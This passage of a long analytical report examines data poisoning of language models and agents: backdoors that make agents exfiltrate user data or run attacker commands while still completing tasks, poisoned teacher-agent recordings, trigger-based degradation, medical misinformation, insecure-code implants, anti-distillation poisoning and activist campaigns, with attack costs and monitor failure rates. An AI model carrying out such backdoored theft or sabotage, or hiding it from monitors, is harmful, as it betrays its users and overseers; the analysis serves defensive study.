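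| Model | Strict: clean | Strict: poisoned | Loose: clean | Loose: poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

Shao and colleagues emphasise the rise of 0.33 for Llama-3-8B, the largest of the four on this dataset. More than half of that rise comes from the model abandoning the user's task. On the loose measure the rise is 0.15, because the clean model already completed 56% of the injected tasks, often alongside the user's own.

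The loose measure is more relevant to a data thief. If an agent sends off the user's files but still finishes the user's work, the user has less reason to investigate than if it had stopped working.

Shao and colleagues call the attack stealthy because the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on tests of general knowledge, science and maths. But a developer who cares about prompt injection will test for it, and a model should fail that test if well-known attacks succeed against it nearly twice as often, though a model whose backdoor needs a secret password would pass.

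Without a password, the poisoning also helps every other criminal who tries prompt injection on that model, although the attacker did all the work. Poisoning makes sense for somebody who plans to attack on a large scale or wants to discredit the developer. Others would do better to wait for someone else to poison the model, or to look for an injection that already works.

### Poisoning the agent that collects the data

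Developers often train a small agent on recordings of a larger "teacher" agent browsing websites or using tools. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) showed that an outsider who controls a website or online tool could exploit this by planting an instruction in it. If the teacher encounters the instruction and obeys it, its mistake becomes a training example without the attacker ever touching the dataset.

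In a simulation of a shop's customer service, a tool's output included an instruction for the agent to send a customer's personal details to an outside server. The teacher obeyed the instruction in 200 of 4,000 recorded examples. A 7-billion-parameter model obeyed it 17% of the time before training on the recordings and 100% afterwards. In a web-browsing test with an 8-billion-parameter model, 2.3% of the examples were poisoned, and obedience rose from 41% to 92%.

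These figures compare the models before and after training. Comparing them with the same models trained on clean recordings would be fairer, because the training also taught them to use tools and websites. The browsing model completed under 1% of its tasks before training and 16% afterwards, and a model that can barely operate a browser may also fail at theft. Boisvert and colleagues also tested the agents only on the instruction that the teacher had encountered, so the results do not show that the agents became more likely to obey such instructions in general.

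The researchers also put poisoned recordings directly into the customer-service data, as a dishonest supplier could. Forty poisoned recordings among 4,000 had no effect, 80 led to data theft in 1% of tasks, and 100 led to it in 97%. When they gave one of the poisoned agents reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, its task success rate rose from 35% to 45%, but it still stole data in 99.6% of tests with the trigger. The reward depended only on whether the agent completed the task, and stealing the data did not prevent that.

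Another planted behaviour, which sent the browsing agent to the attacker's website, worked 69% of the time but left the agent completing only 5% of its tasks. Users would complain about an agent that failed so often. Theft is easier to hide than sabotage because the victim still gets what they asked for.

### Who would profit?

Data thieves have the clearest motive to plant such a trigger. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the subject of a conversation. The agent looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker's server, disguised as an ordinary request for information. The server replies with text that steers the conversation, so the user may reveal more with every turn.

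A thief can also profit from a low success rate. If 10,000 agents read a page containing the rare string and each had the 1.8% chance of writing the command that Hu and colleagues measured, about 180 would write it. But the thief would first have to get half a million documents into a corpus without anyone noticing. The thief could instead put an ordinary prompt injection on the page without poisoning any training data. In tests by Boisvert and colleagues, unpoisoned models followed such injections 17% to 41% of the time.

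Another drawback of the fixed command is that it contains the address of the attacker's server, which therefore appears in every poisoned document on the public web. The attacker has to keep that address running until a model trained on the documents is in use, which may take years. If an investigator finds one of the documents, the authorities can seize the address, making the command useless in every copy of the model. The password backdoor avoids this problem because the attacker supplies the instruction and the address later.

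Intruders who want to get into one particular organisation have more reason to use data poisoning. They may have no way to put text in front of its agents, and they don't need one if the trigger is ordinary text the agents already read. The company's name in a file path, a project's code name or the title of an internal tool could all serve, if the attacker knows them. The target would also have to use a model trained on the poisoned data, which the attacker can't arrange, so the method suits an intelligence service that can wait and has several targets. A software supplier's name would be a less precise trigger because its customers' computers also have folders with that name, so the attack would reach more victims but more people might notice it.

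Zhang and colleagues suggested that website owners who want to stop machines from reading their pages could use a trigger that makes models produce gibberish. This makes little sense for a single publisher, which would have to poison the training data of every major developer and wait for new models, when it could block known crawlers or put its articles behind a login today. Blocking works less well against crawlers that disguise themselves, and publishers as a group might value a trigger that no crawler can evade. But a trigger used by thousands of publishers would not stay secret for long, and once developers knew the string, they could remove it from web pages before passing them to the model.

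### What sandboxes and permission checks leave to gain

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what an agent does than to guarantee clean training data. Whatever the trigger, the agent eventually has to act, and software outside the model can block the action. One such control is a sandbox, a closed-off environment, such as a temporary virtual computer, that keeps the agent's commands from reaching the rest of the machine. Permission checks limit which files, tools and internet addresses the agent may use, or require a person to approve risky actions.

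Such measures can remove most of what an intruder would gain from a planted command. If the agent may contact only approved addresses, the download fails. If the agent works in a temporary sandbox without passwords or private files, the script still runs, but there is little worth stealing. But this protection depends on how the user has set up the agent, and people give coding agents wide access because it makes them more useful.

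Requiring the user to approve commands is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Programmers often install software by downloading a script and running it, so someone who has just asked for a remote set-up may approve the attacker's command without checking the address it downloads from. The ordinary-text trigger in Hu and colleagues' experiment appeared in this kind of request.

Data theft is harder to prevent because an agent may need both the data and a way to send it. A customer-service agent, for example, has to read people's addresses and pass some of them to a courier. Boisvert and colleagues note that if a company restricts outside connections, a backdoor could still make the agent send confidential material through an approved email service, delete data or change who has access to an account. They also tested two programs that inspect an agent's inputs and actions while it works. Neither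 program stopped any thefts in the customer-service test, and the better one reduced the theft rate only from 92% to 85% in the browsing test.

A company can still limit the damage by using one agent to read strangers' web pages and another, without access to the open web, to handle customer records. A rare string planted on a web page would then reach only the first agent, which has no valuable data to send. An ordinary-text trigger could reach the second agent through a customer's own request, so that agent would also need a short list of places where it may send the records.

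## Can poisoning make a model fail at chosen tasks?

Researchers have poisoned training data to make small models fail whenever a chosen name comes up, without making them worse at anything else. It is much less certain that an outsider could do this to a leading model.

Targeted degradation means damaging a model's work on one subject, for one customer or at one kind of job, without lowering its scores on public benchmarks. General damage is less useful to an attacker, because the developer would notice it before releasing the model and could retrain without the suspect data. A denial-of-service backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears, but then the model produces gibberish, which is easy to notice. A false claim about a vaccine or a small security flaw in a program might never raise suspicion.

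Benchmarks can easily miss this kind of damage because they report averages. Suppose a medical exam has 1,000 questions, ten of them about vaccines, and poisoning cuts a model's accuracy on those ten from 80% to 40%. The total score falls by only

0.01 × 40 = 0.4 percentage points.

If a model scores 80% on a 1,000-question exam, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so a developer would attribute a drop that small to chance. If the model fails only when a trigger appears, and no exam question contains that trigger, the score doesn't fall at all.

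### A hundred examples about James Bond

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) taught models to misjudge any text that mentioned a chosen name, mostly James Bond, as a stand-in for a politician or a brand. The models had 770 million to 11 billion parameters and had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no training on human preferences, so the results are now dated. The attacker's access was realistic for the time, because anyone could submit tasks to the fine-tuning collection they used.

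The researchers trained the models on ten datasets about judging sentiment or spotting abuse, with about 500 examples each, and poisoned five of them. Most of the poisoned examples were hostile texts that mentioned the name James Bond but were labeled positive or "harmless". The researchers then tested the models on 13 tasks not used in training, from product reviews to hate speech. With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the data, the 3-billion-parameter model misjudged 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned the name, while its accuracy on ordinary text did not change.

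The paper's abstract describes giving phrases a negative meaning, but in nearly all the tests Wan and colleagues gave them a positive one. When they tried a negative meaning, the models misjudged 81% of the texts.

In one published example, a model poisoned to treat the name James Bond as positive fails to detect the threat in a message saying that anyone who likes James Bond films deserves to be shot. If a website used such a model to screen posts, a harasser could get threats past it by including the name.

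The attack also worked, though less well, when every label was correct. A hundred such examples made the model misjudge 55.6% of the test texts, and 400 made it misjudge 77.6%. The researchers looked for positive texts that repeated the name and that a model was inclined to misread as negative. They based this on a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word or phrase. When it trains on a text with a positive label, it raises the name's weight in proportion to

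*x* / (1 + e^*z*),

where *x* is the number of times the name appears and *z* is the classifier's score for the text, with negative numbers for text that looks hostile. A text that mentions the name three times and scores −2 gives 2.6, while one that mentions it once and scores 2 gives 0.12. The well-chosen text therefore moves the weight about 22 times as far, and a reviewer who checked its label would find nothing wrong.

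Choosing examples this way mainly helped the poison spread to different kinds of task. With 100 wrongly labelled examples, random choices did better on new sentiment tasks (83.8% against 69.2%) but much worse on new abuse-spotting tasks (37.7% against 70.7%).

These results depend heavily on how long the developer trains. The attack worked 92.8% of the time after ten passes through the data, but only 21.4% of the time after two. A developer who fine-tunes for one or two passes would probably get a much weaker backdoor from the same poison.

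### Why variety mattered more than quantity

Wan and colleagues also tried to make models fail at any task, such as translating or summarising, when the text mentioned the name. They trained on 756 tasks and tested on 119 from categories absent from training. In the more successful version, they replaced the correct answer in each poisoned example with the name itself. The models often wrote a single character or stopped at once, rather than repeating the name. Their answers averaged two characters, compared with 27 for a clean model.

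The researchers then kept the number of poisoned examples at 756 and changed how many tasks they spread them across:

| Tasks poisoned | Poisoned examples per task | Average drop in score when the name appears |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8.1 points |
| 2 | 378 | 10.6 points |
| 18 | 42 | 8.0 to 43.5 points, depending on the run |
| 36 | 21 | 42.9 to 46.0 points |

The likely explanation is that a model can fit poisoned examples from two tasks by learning only that the name changes the answer in those tasks. Another hundred examples from the same tasks strengthen that rule but teach the model nothing about translation. Examples from 36 tasks have little in common except the name, so the simplest rule that fits them all is to fail whenever the name appears. Reinforcement learning may have spread Rando and Tramèr's jailbreak to new topics for a similar reason.

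The number of examples within each task mattered far less. Five per task still cut scores on the new tasks by 38.8 points on average. The poison accounts for about 31 of those points, since putting James Bond into the test texts also lowered the clean model's scores by 8.1 points. The clean model lost points partly because the researchers did not change the reference answers to match, so a correct summary could lose marks for using the new name.

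On texts without the name, the poisoned model scored 47.4 and the clean one 46.2, so the poisoned model would have looked slightly better on a benchmark. But users would soon complain about an assistant whose answers were two characters long. A saboteur would do better with wrong answers that look competent, which this experiment did not test.

The results are also a poor guide to frontier models, because model size affected the two attacks differently. The sentiment attack worked better on larger models, but in the attack on all tasks, the model with 770 million parameters lost 36.9 points and the one with 11 billion lost only 25.

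Poison could also cause the opposite failure, an answer that does not end. A model finishes its answer by producing a special token, and long training examples without that token could teach it to continue until it reaches the provider's length limit. If an answer that should take 300 tokens ran to a limit of 16,000, somebody would have to pay for about 53 times as many tokens. But runaway answers are easy to spot, and software outside the model can cut them off, so this attack would be better suited to running up a victim's bill for a few days than to corrupting the victim's work for a year.

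### Filters with a blind spot

Companies use language models to screen emails and sort security alerts, and a criminal could profit if a model missed certain threats. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes an altered model that confidently classifies every email from one chosen domain as safe, even if it is malicious. Training it took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The same technique produced a coding model that added a malicious script to web pages. In both cases, the person who planted the flaw also controlled the training and would have published the finished model. This is model poisoning, and it doesn't show that someone could get the same result by posting text on the web.

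Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, studied models for work such as analysing security alerts. They found that fine-tuning on a small dataset could make a model seem better at the job while giving it a significant bias. A buyer would normally compare two models on overall accuracy, and so might choose the poisoned one because it scored higher.

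A phishing gang with such a blind spot to exploit doesn't have to rewrite its emails until they get through, because it can send anything from the favoured address. But it has to keep using that address, and once a victim reports a fraudulent email, the company can block the sender without knowing that its filter has a backdoor.

### Vaccine misinformation that exams missed

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) describes the best-known experiment on a high-stakes subject, which needed no trigger. The researchers added false medical articles to The Pile, an open collection of text for training language models. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they used AI to generate 150,000 articles within 24 hours. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation,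 which increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%.

Whether the 4.8% means percentage points or a proportion of the original rate, it amounts to fewer than one additional harmful answer in 20. The risk to a single patient would change little, but a popular assistant that answers millions of medical questions could still mislead many people.

More worryingly, the usual tests missed the poisoning. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that summarises the experiment, reports that performance on standard language benchmarks did not change. The team caught 91.9% of the harmful answers by checking the models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. Almost one in five of the answers this check flagged was harmless.

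The team attacked The Pile, but some accounts make the experiment sound more like an attack on commercial models. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where senior researcher Eric Oermann works, says the team put misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2, although outsiders cannot retrain GPT-4 from scratch.

The number of poisoned articles needed for a frontier model is uncertain. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 150 times as large as the one in the vaccine test. An attacker would still need only 2,000 articles if the effect depends on their number alone, but 300,000 if it depends on their share of the corpus. The requirement may be closer to 300,000, because accurate text about vaccines would compete with the poisoned articles, as clean examples about Joe Biden competed with the poisoned ones about him. The team's method could produce 300,000 articles in about two days, so the main obstacle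 would be getting them into the corpus.

A rare medicine might be an easier target than vaccines. The supplement to Alber and colleagues' paper lists how often medical terms occur in The Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common, and the names of particular medicines are among the rarest. A few hundred false articles could make up a large share of a model's training data about an obscure drug. But fewer patients would ask about it, and those who did would often have a specialist who knew the drug well.

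An attacker with access to a model's weights can be more precise. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), researchers planted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, and tested the method on 1,025 such facts. The model's performance on other biomedical tasks held up. This shows that a medical model can contain a false fact and remain otherwise competent, but it doesn't show that poisoned web pages could plant one as precisely.

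According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, prompt injection (for instance, through a clinical note) is often a more pressing risk than data poisoning for medical tools that retrieve documents or act as agents.

### Insecure code for a chosen project

Code completion was an early target, because a program can work perfectly and still let an intruder in. *You Autocomplete Me* (2021) examined poisoning of code-completion models before chatbots were widely used. Schneier on Security's *Subverting LLM Coders* describes a successor from 2024, CodeBreaker. Earlier attacks often placed malicious code in comments or other irrelevant parts of a file, where a reviewer might find it. CodeBreaker uses a model such as GPT-4 to rewrite vulnerable code so that it still does its job but gets past security scanners. Both the poisoned examples and the code that the victim's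 model later writes are meant to pass inspection.

CodeBreaker poisons fine-tuning data, as do most experiments on insecure code, and the results vary. Hillel and colleagues found insecure code fairly easy to plant, while most of the OpenAI models that Bowen and colleagues tested did not learn to write it. There is less evidence from pre-training, partly because researchers can reliably test a backdoor for vulnerable code only after fine-tuning a model for the task, according to Anthropic. They can check for gibberish during pre-training.

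In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the software security company Semgrep, showed how cheaply someone could sabotage a coding model. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, she fine-tuned an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. She first trained it to swap JavaScript coding conventions even when explicitly instructed not to. Then, with ten poisoned examples, she got it to write code that would let attackers run commands on someone else's machine. The whole process took about an hour and cost under $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

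Digital Trends does not name the model or give a success rate, reporting only that the flaw appeared "reliably". It also does not specify whether the ten examples were mixed with clean ones, so the number is hard to compare with the thresholds in other experiments. It also matters whether the flaw had a trigger, because a model that wrote vulnerable code for everybody would fail an ordinary security test. A French news report, *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, describes planted behaviours that appear only under particular conditions.

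The low price covers making the model but not persuading people to use it. As flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* points out, a maliciously fine-tuned model is a new file with a new cryptographic fingerprint, so people who download the official release and check its fingerprint are safe. This is a good answer to the demonstration, but the check does not help if the developer's own training data was poisoned, because the official release would then carry the flaw. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) acknowledges that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. It also argues that researchers have no reliable way to find such a backdoor, especially one aimed at a particular user, so the absence of known cases is only modest reassurance.

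Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, gives a clearer example of targeted degradation. He altered five open-weight models with different designs so that they inserted malicious code when editing one chosen software project and otherwise worked normally. This is a security vendor's demonstration, and it again assumes that the attacker controls the model. But it lets the attacker choose which project to harm, which a general tendency to write insecure code does not.

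The attacker's problem is finding the victims. If a poisoned model leaves security holes in thousands of private programs, the attacker may not know which companies used the model or where the holes are. With an open-source project, the attacker can read every change and see when the flaw arrives. The maintainers can read the changes too, so the flaw must survive their review, and a method like CodeBreaker's would be most useful in that case.

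### When nobody planted the errors

Models also learn false medical claims and insecure code from the ordinary web. Oermann told NYU Langone that relying on unverified data makes models "vulnerable to low-quality, and sometimes inaccurate, information." Karlsen and Eilertsen count biased data as poisoning even when it is introduced unintentionally.

For broad subjects, ordinary errors in training data may well do as much harm as an attacker could. The Pile came from real sources, so it presumably already contained some false claims about vaccines, and Alber and colleagues measured the effect of adding more. A developer's choice of health websites might easily change the rate of harmful answers as much as their 2,000 planted articles did.

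Correctly labelled data could also cause harm by accident. The James Bond examples were all labelled correctly, yet the model learned from them to misjudge hostile texts that mentioned the name. A small fine-tuning dataset in which a company's name happens to appear only in favourable reviews could have a similar effect, though probably a weaker one, because Wan and colleagues searched for the examples that would mislead the model most.

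Failures that depend on who the customer is are unlikely to be accidental. Bad code in the training data from the web may lead a model to handle passwords insecurely in every project, but it wouldn't explain why the model did so in only one. A company that suspects sabotage could run the same programming task many times with the real project name and many times with an invented one, then compare the answers. If the security holes consistently disappeared with the invented name, ordinary bad code would be an unlikely cause.

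Such a comparison would not always reveal an attacker, because developers also make models worse at chosen tasks on purpose. Semgrep notes that companies train models to reject some requests about hacking, and that users may disagree about whether a given behaviour is poisoning or alignment. If an assistant refuses to analyse an exploit for a security engineer, the failure is targeted, but it is probably due to the company's policy.

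## Would companies or activists poison models to harm their makers?

Activists already publish corrupted text in the hope that AI companies will train on it. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of one company poisoning another's training data. OWASP lists a competitor planting falsified documents as an example scenario, but gives no real instance. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that companies never do this, because a company with a disappointing model may never learn the cause, and one that discovered sabotage might keep quiet. But most companies would have little to gain from trying.

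### What a rival could gain

If a developer finds the poison before release, it may have to repeat an expensive training run. If it misses the poison, the launch may go badly and customers may leave.

An economic model by Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, gives an idea of how many might leave. It covers a leading AI company and a cheaper rival that copies it. It does not include sabotage, but its formula for dividing the customers can be applied to it. A customer who values quality at *s* per unit chooses the leader if

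*s* ≥ (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / (*q*₁ − *q*₂),

where *p*₁ and *q*₁ are the price and quality of the leader's model, and *p*₂ and *q*₂ those of the rival's. Suppose the leader offers quality 10 at a price of 5, the rival offers quality 8 at 3.6, and customers' values of *s* are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The threshold is 1.4 / 2 = 0.7, so the leader gets 30% of customers. If poison lowered the leader's quality to 9.6, the threshold would rise to 1.4 / 1.6 = 0.875, and its share would fall to 12.5%. A 4% loss of quality would send more than half of its customers to the rival.

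This example overstates what the saboteur would gain. It assumes that customers notice the damage and that the leader doesn't react, but the leader could keep selling its previous model if it noticed the damage first. Failures on a few chosen tasks are easier to miss, but they would also drive away fewer customers. In a market with several companies, some of the departing customers would go to companies other than the saboteur.

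### Why the web is a poor place to do it

A company that plants poison on the public web may end up collecting it in the training data for its own next model. The company knows where it put the poison and can filter it out, but the filter is then a written record of the plot, and the engineers who maintain it become witnesses. The company also can't tell whether its rival has collected the poison, and may wait many months to see any effect.

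If the poisoning were discovered, the saboteur could lose its own customers and be sued. Suppose, with invented figures, that the poison has a 2% chance of winning the saboteur $300 million in business and a 1% chance of causing a scandal that costs it $5 billion. The expected gain is $6 million and the expected loss is $50 million. The gamble is worse for bigger companies. A failing start-up has less to lose, but it may go out of business before the poison takes effect.

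Companies can also gain more by using the same effort to promote themselves. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) describes sellers of peptides who spammed a Reddit forum for "biohackers" to influence AI answers. A company that promotes itself this way keeps the benefit, but if it damages one rival, all its other rivals benefit too. Some competitors also need the leader's model to be good, because they train their own models on its answers.

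### Insiders and suppliers

Someone who works for the victim, or sells it data, can avoid most of these problems. A data vendor knows which customer will receive a batch, so it can poison that customer's data without affecting anyone else. Post-training data may affect a model within weeks, and an employee may be able to watch the results. But employers and customers know who these people are, and a rival that paid them would have to trust them to keep the secret.

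The best-known case of alleged sabotage by an insider involves code rather than training data. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, dismissed an intern in August 2024. According to TechNode (2024), the company accused him of tampering with the code of an internal model-training project in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. It sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), plus expenses and a public apology. Chinese companies often sue employees, but The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) calls it unusual to sue an intern, or to demand so much.

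Fortune (2024) describes social media posts claiming that a ByteDance intern had in effect planted a virus in the company's training system and caused up to $10 million in losses. ByteDance said he had disrupted one research project in its commercialisation team but had not affected official projects or other business. Wency Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that the company gave "maliciously interfering" as its reason for dismissing him.

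Both accounts may be unreliable, because the posts were rumours and ByteDance had reason to play down the damage. The accusations in the lawsuit are also not a court's findings. If they are true, they show that a junior employee with a grievance can disrupt training, and that his employer can identify him within about three months. They do not involve poisoned data or a competitor.

### Poison for a rival that copies

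A company can also poison the answers a competitor collects from its model. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models, but some also distill a competitor's without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic says it traced each campaign with high confidence, but it is accusing its own competitors. Fortune (2026) presents the line between theft and standard industry practice as open to dispute.

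For the company being copied, poisoning its own answers has clear advantages over poisoning the web. It can send altered answers only to suspicious accounts and keep those answers out of its own training data. The effect may also come sooner, since Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make Claude's outputs less useful for copying without making them worse for legitimate customers, but it does not explain how they work.

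Researchers have published several methods. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) states the aim as two conditions:

accuracy of a copy trained on normal answers − accuracy of a copy trained on altered answers > δ,

accuracy of the original model before alteration − its accuracy afterwards ≤ ε.

The copy should lose a lot of accuracy (more than δ), and the original should lose little (at most ε).

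Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, tried to achieve this by changing how a model picks each token of its written reasoning. The defender does not know which model the copier will train, so it uses a small model as a stand-in. It works out which change to the stand-in's weights would make it worse at, say, maths, and makes a second version moved slightly in that direction. A token that the worsened version finds more likely than the original does is a harmful one to learn from, because training on it pushes a model the same way. The defender therefore picks such tokens more often, with

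probability of a token ∝ exp(log *p* / τ + λΔ).

Here *p* is the probability the defender's model normally gives the token, and τ controls how random its choices are. Δ measures how much more likely the token is under the worsened version than under the original stand-in, and λ sets the strength of the poison. Suppose two tokens normally have probabilities of 60% and 40%, τ is 1, and λΔ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Their weights become 0.6 and 0.4 × e ≈ 1.09, so the model picks the second token 64% of the time.

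The researchers protected a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the stand-in, and trained a Llama model of similar size as the copy. The protected model still answered 70% of maths problems correctly while producing reasoning that left the copy worse than if it had never trained on it. Making the protected model's choices more random did the same damage only when its own accuracy fell to 20%. The method worked even though the copy came from a different model family than the stand-in, but all three models were small. Stronger poison also makes the protected model less accurate, which paying customers would notice.

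*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that a copier can defeat earlier poisoning methods by filtering answers, resampling them or asking a small language model to flag suspicious ones. The paper's own method targets "thought anchors", the steps that the rest of the reasoning depends on most, while keeping the text coherent.

Even a partial defence may make copying less profitable. In the model by Sen and colleagues, the quality of a copy trained on *n* tokens is

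*q*(*n*) = *q*_max − *k* / *n*^*t*,

where *q*_max is the best quality it can reach, *t* is between 0 and 1, and *k* is larger when the tokens teach less. If poison doubled *k* and *t* were 0.5, the copier would need four times as many tokens for the same quality. Users might lose out, though. Sen and colleagues find that copying can benefit users by improving the choice of models, and that penalties which stop it altogether let the leader charge monopoly prices. Poison that worked equally well might do the same.

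Decoy data has been reported in one commercial product, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) confirms that Anthropic accidentally published the agent's source code in March 2026. The blogger alex000kim (2026) found a switch in the code that sends Anthropic's server a request to insert descriptions of fake tools into the prompt, so that anybody recording the traffic to train a competing model would record the fakes too. Trend Micro also describes this mechanism. The leaked code shows that Anthropic built a decoy, but not how often it used the decoy or whether any competitor trained on it. Leaving decoys in one's own traffic also differs from tampering with a rival's dataset, because the decoys reach only those who copy the traffic.

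### The movement to poison AI

Activists have no market share to protect, and some want to damage every company's models. The most ambitious project is Poison Fountain, which appeared in January 2026. Website owners add hidden links to their pages, and crawlers that follow the links receive a practically endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. According to Futurism, an anonymous source told The Register that the organisers work for major American AI companies. On their website, the organisers cite Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about AI and write, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." They argue that regulation alone cannot stop a technology that has already spread around the world.

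Other people have a more practical reason, which is that crawlers sometimes overwhelm their sites with requests. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes a free program that feeds crawlers generated nonsense to try to make scraping unprofitable. This could work without damaging any model if filtering out the nonsense cost the crawler's owner enough.

Artists use Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, to protect their pictures from image generators. It makes changes that people hardly notice, but a generator that trains on the altered pictures learns the wrong association and might draw a cat when asked for a dog. In laboratory tests, its developers found that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt how Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator from 2023, draws a single subject. That result does not carry over to text, which cannot be altered as subtly,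 and it does not show that Nightshade has damaged any company's product.

The Reddit forum r/PoisonAI, for people who want to mislead AI systems, began in January 2026. Exame's *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026) gives it 34,000 members, and AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) gives it 46,000 followers. Its founder told Exame that the motive was simply hatred of generative AI. The forum's best-known success was getting the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This was not data poisoning, because the summary relied on Reddit posts and a fake local news site that the software had retrieved from the web. Posts on the forum could still end up in training data, since Google pays Reddit $60 million a year to train on its conversations.

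### Has it damaged any model?

Nobody appears to have measured whether Poison Fountain, iocaine or the Reddit forum has made any language model worse. Futurism's article does not establish how many websites will take part in Poison Fountain or whether companies can easily filter out its code.

Poison Fountain may do little harm. Unlike a backdoor with a rare trigger, buggy code has to compete with all the correct code in the corpus, and even a million pages of it would be only about 0.05% of a monthly Common Crawl release. Developers can remove plain nonsense fairly easily, but code with subtle errors might get through because it can look normal and even run. Comparing models trained with and without a sample of Poison Fountain's pages, as suggested for Pravda's, would test their effect.

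### Civil disobedience or vandalism?

An article from The Conversation, carried by Stuff (2026), compares data poisoning to Rosa Parks' refusal to give up her bus seat and to hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls during labour disputes. Thomson, a lecturer in visual communication, suggests seeing artists' use of poisoning as an innovative response to a violation of their moral rights.

The comparison with Parks is weak. She broke an unjust rule openly and under her own name, while Poison Fountain's organisers are anonymous and want their work to go unnoticed. The salt is a closer comparison, but it also illustrates the critics' main objection, because the hotel guest gets the salty coffee. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a huge risk of collateral damage. If Poison Fountain worked, its victims would include programmers who relied on faulty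 code and the customers who used their software. Large companies can afford better filters than universities and small developers, so the poison might do the most harm to the people with the least power over the industry.

In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) accepts that people can manipulate these systems but doubts that doing so resists the exploitation of creative work or the flood of machine-made text. A false story about a president's death does not help an illustrator get paid, and it adds to the rubbish online.

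Poisoning in self-defence is easier to justify when the poison reaches only those who take content without permission. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plug-in for internet forums, adds the project's hidden links to every page. By default, it also marks the poisoned pages as off limits in robots.txt, a file that well-behaved crawlers check first, so a company that respects the file collects none of the poison. Artists who alter only their own pictures are in a similar position. So are the organisations that, according to eDiscovery Today's *Data Poisoning* (2026), poison their own content to control how AI systems use it. Someone who posts false medical advice on a public forum cannot make this defence, because people will read the advice too.

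Accidental pollution is neither sabotage nor self-defence. The peptide sellers wanted customers, and a parody site wants laughs, but a crawler may collect both.

### What the law could punish

No court appears to have ruled on whether publishing poisoned training data is illegal, so the answer depends on laws written for other purposes and varies by country. The clearest case is an insider who tampers with an employer's systems. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who knowingly send code or information to a computer and intentionally cause damage without authorisation, including harm to the integrity of data. Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorised acts meant to impair a computer or the reliability of its data. The employer can also sue, as ByteDance did.

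A contractor or vendor who deliberately supplied poisoned data could face claims for breach of contract and fraud. A rival that paid for the sabotage could be sued for inducing the breach, and its managers might face conspiracy charges.

Someone who puts poison on their own website is harder to prosecute, because the developer's crawler fetched it uninvited. A warning in robots.txt would help the owner's defence, but publicly declaring an intent to cause damage would weaken it. Posting poison in somebody else's forum may break its rules, and false claims about a competitor's products can lead to a suit for defamation or false advertising even if no model learns them.

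A company that trained on a competitor's poisoned answers would find it awkward to sue, because it would have to explain how it got them. Anthropic says the three Chinese developers broke its terms of service. But if a provider mistook an honest customer for a copier and deliberately altered its answers, that customer could sue because it had paid for normal ones.

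## Which defences work against which attacker?

No defence works against every attacker. The defences that do best in tests detect backdoors that produce a fixed output, such as gibberish or a particular command, but most of them miss propaganda that slants a model's answers. A defender's options also depend on what they can inspect. A developer can inspect its training data, someone who downloads an open model can inspect only the model's weights, and a customer of a commercial chatbot can see only its answers.

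### Records of where data came from

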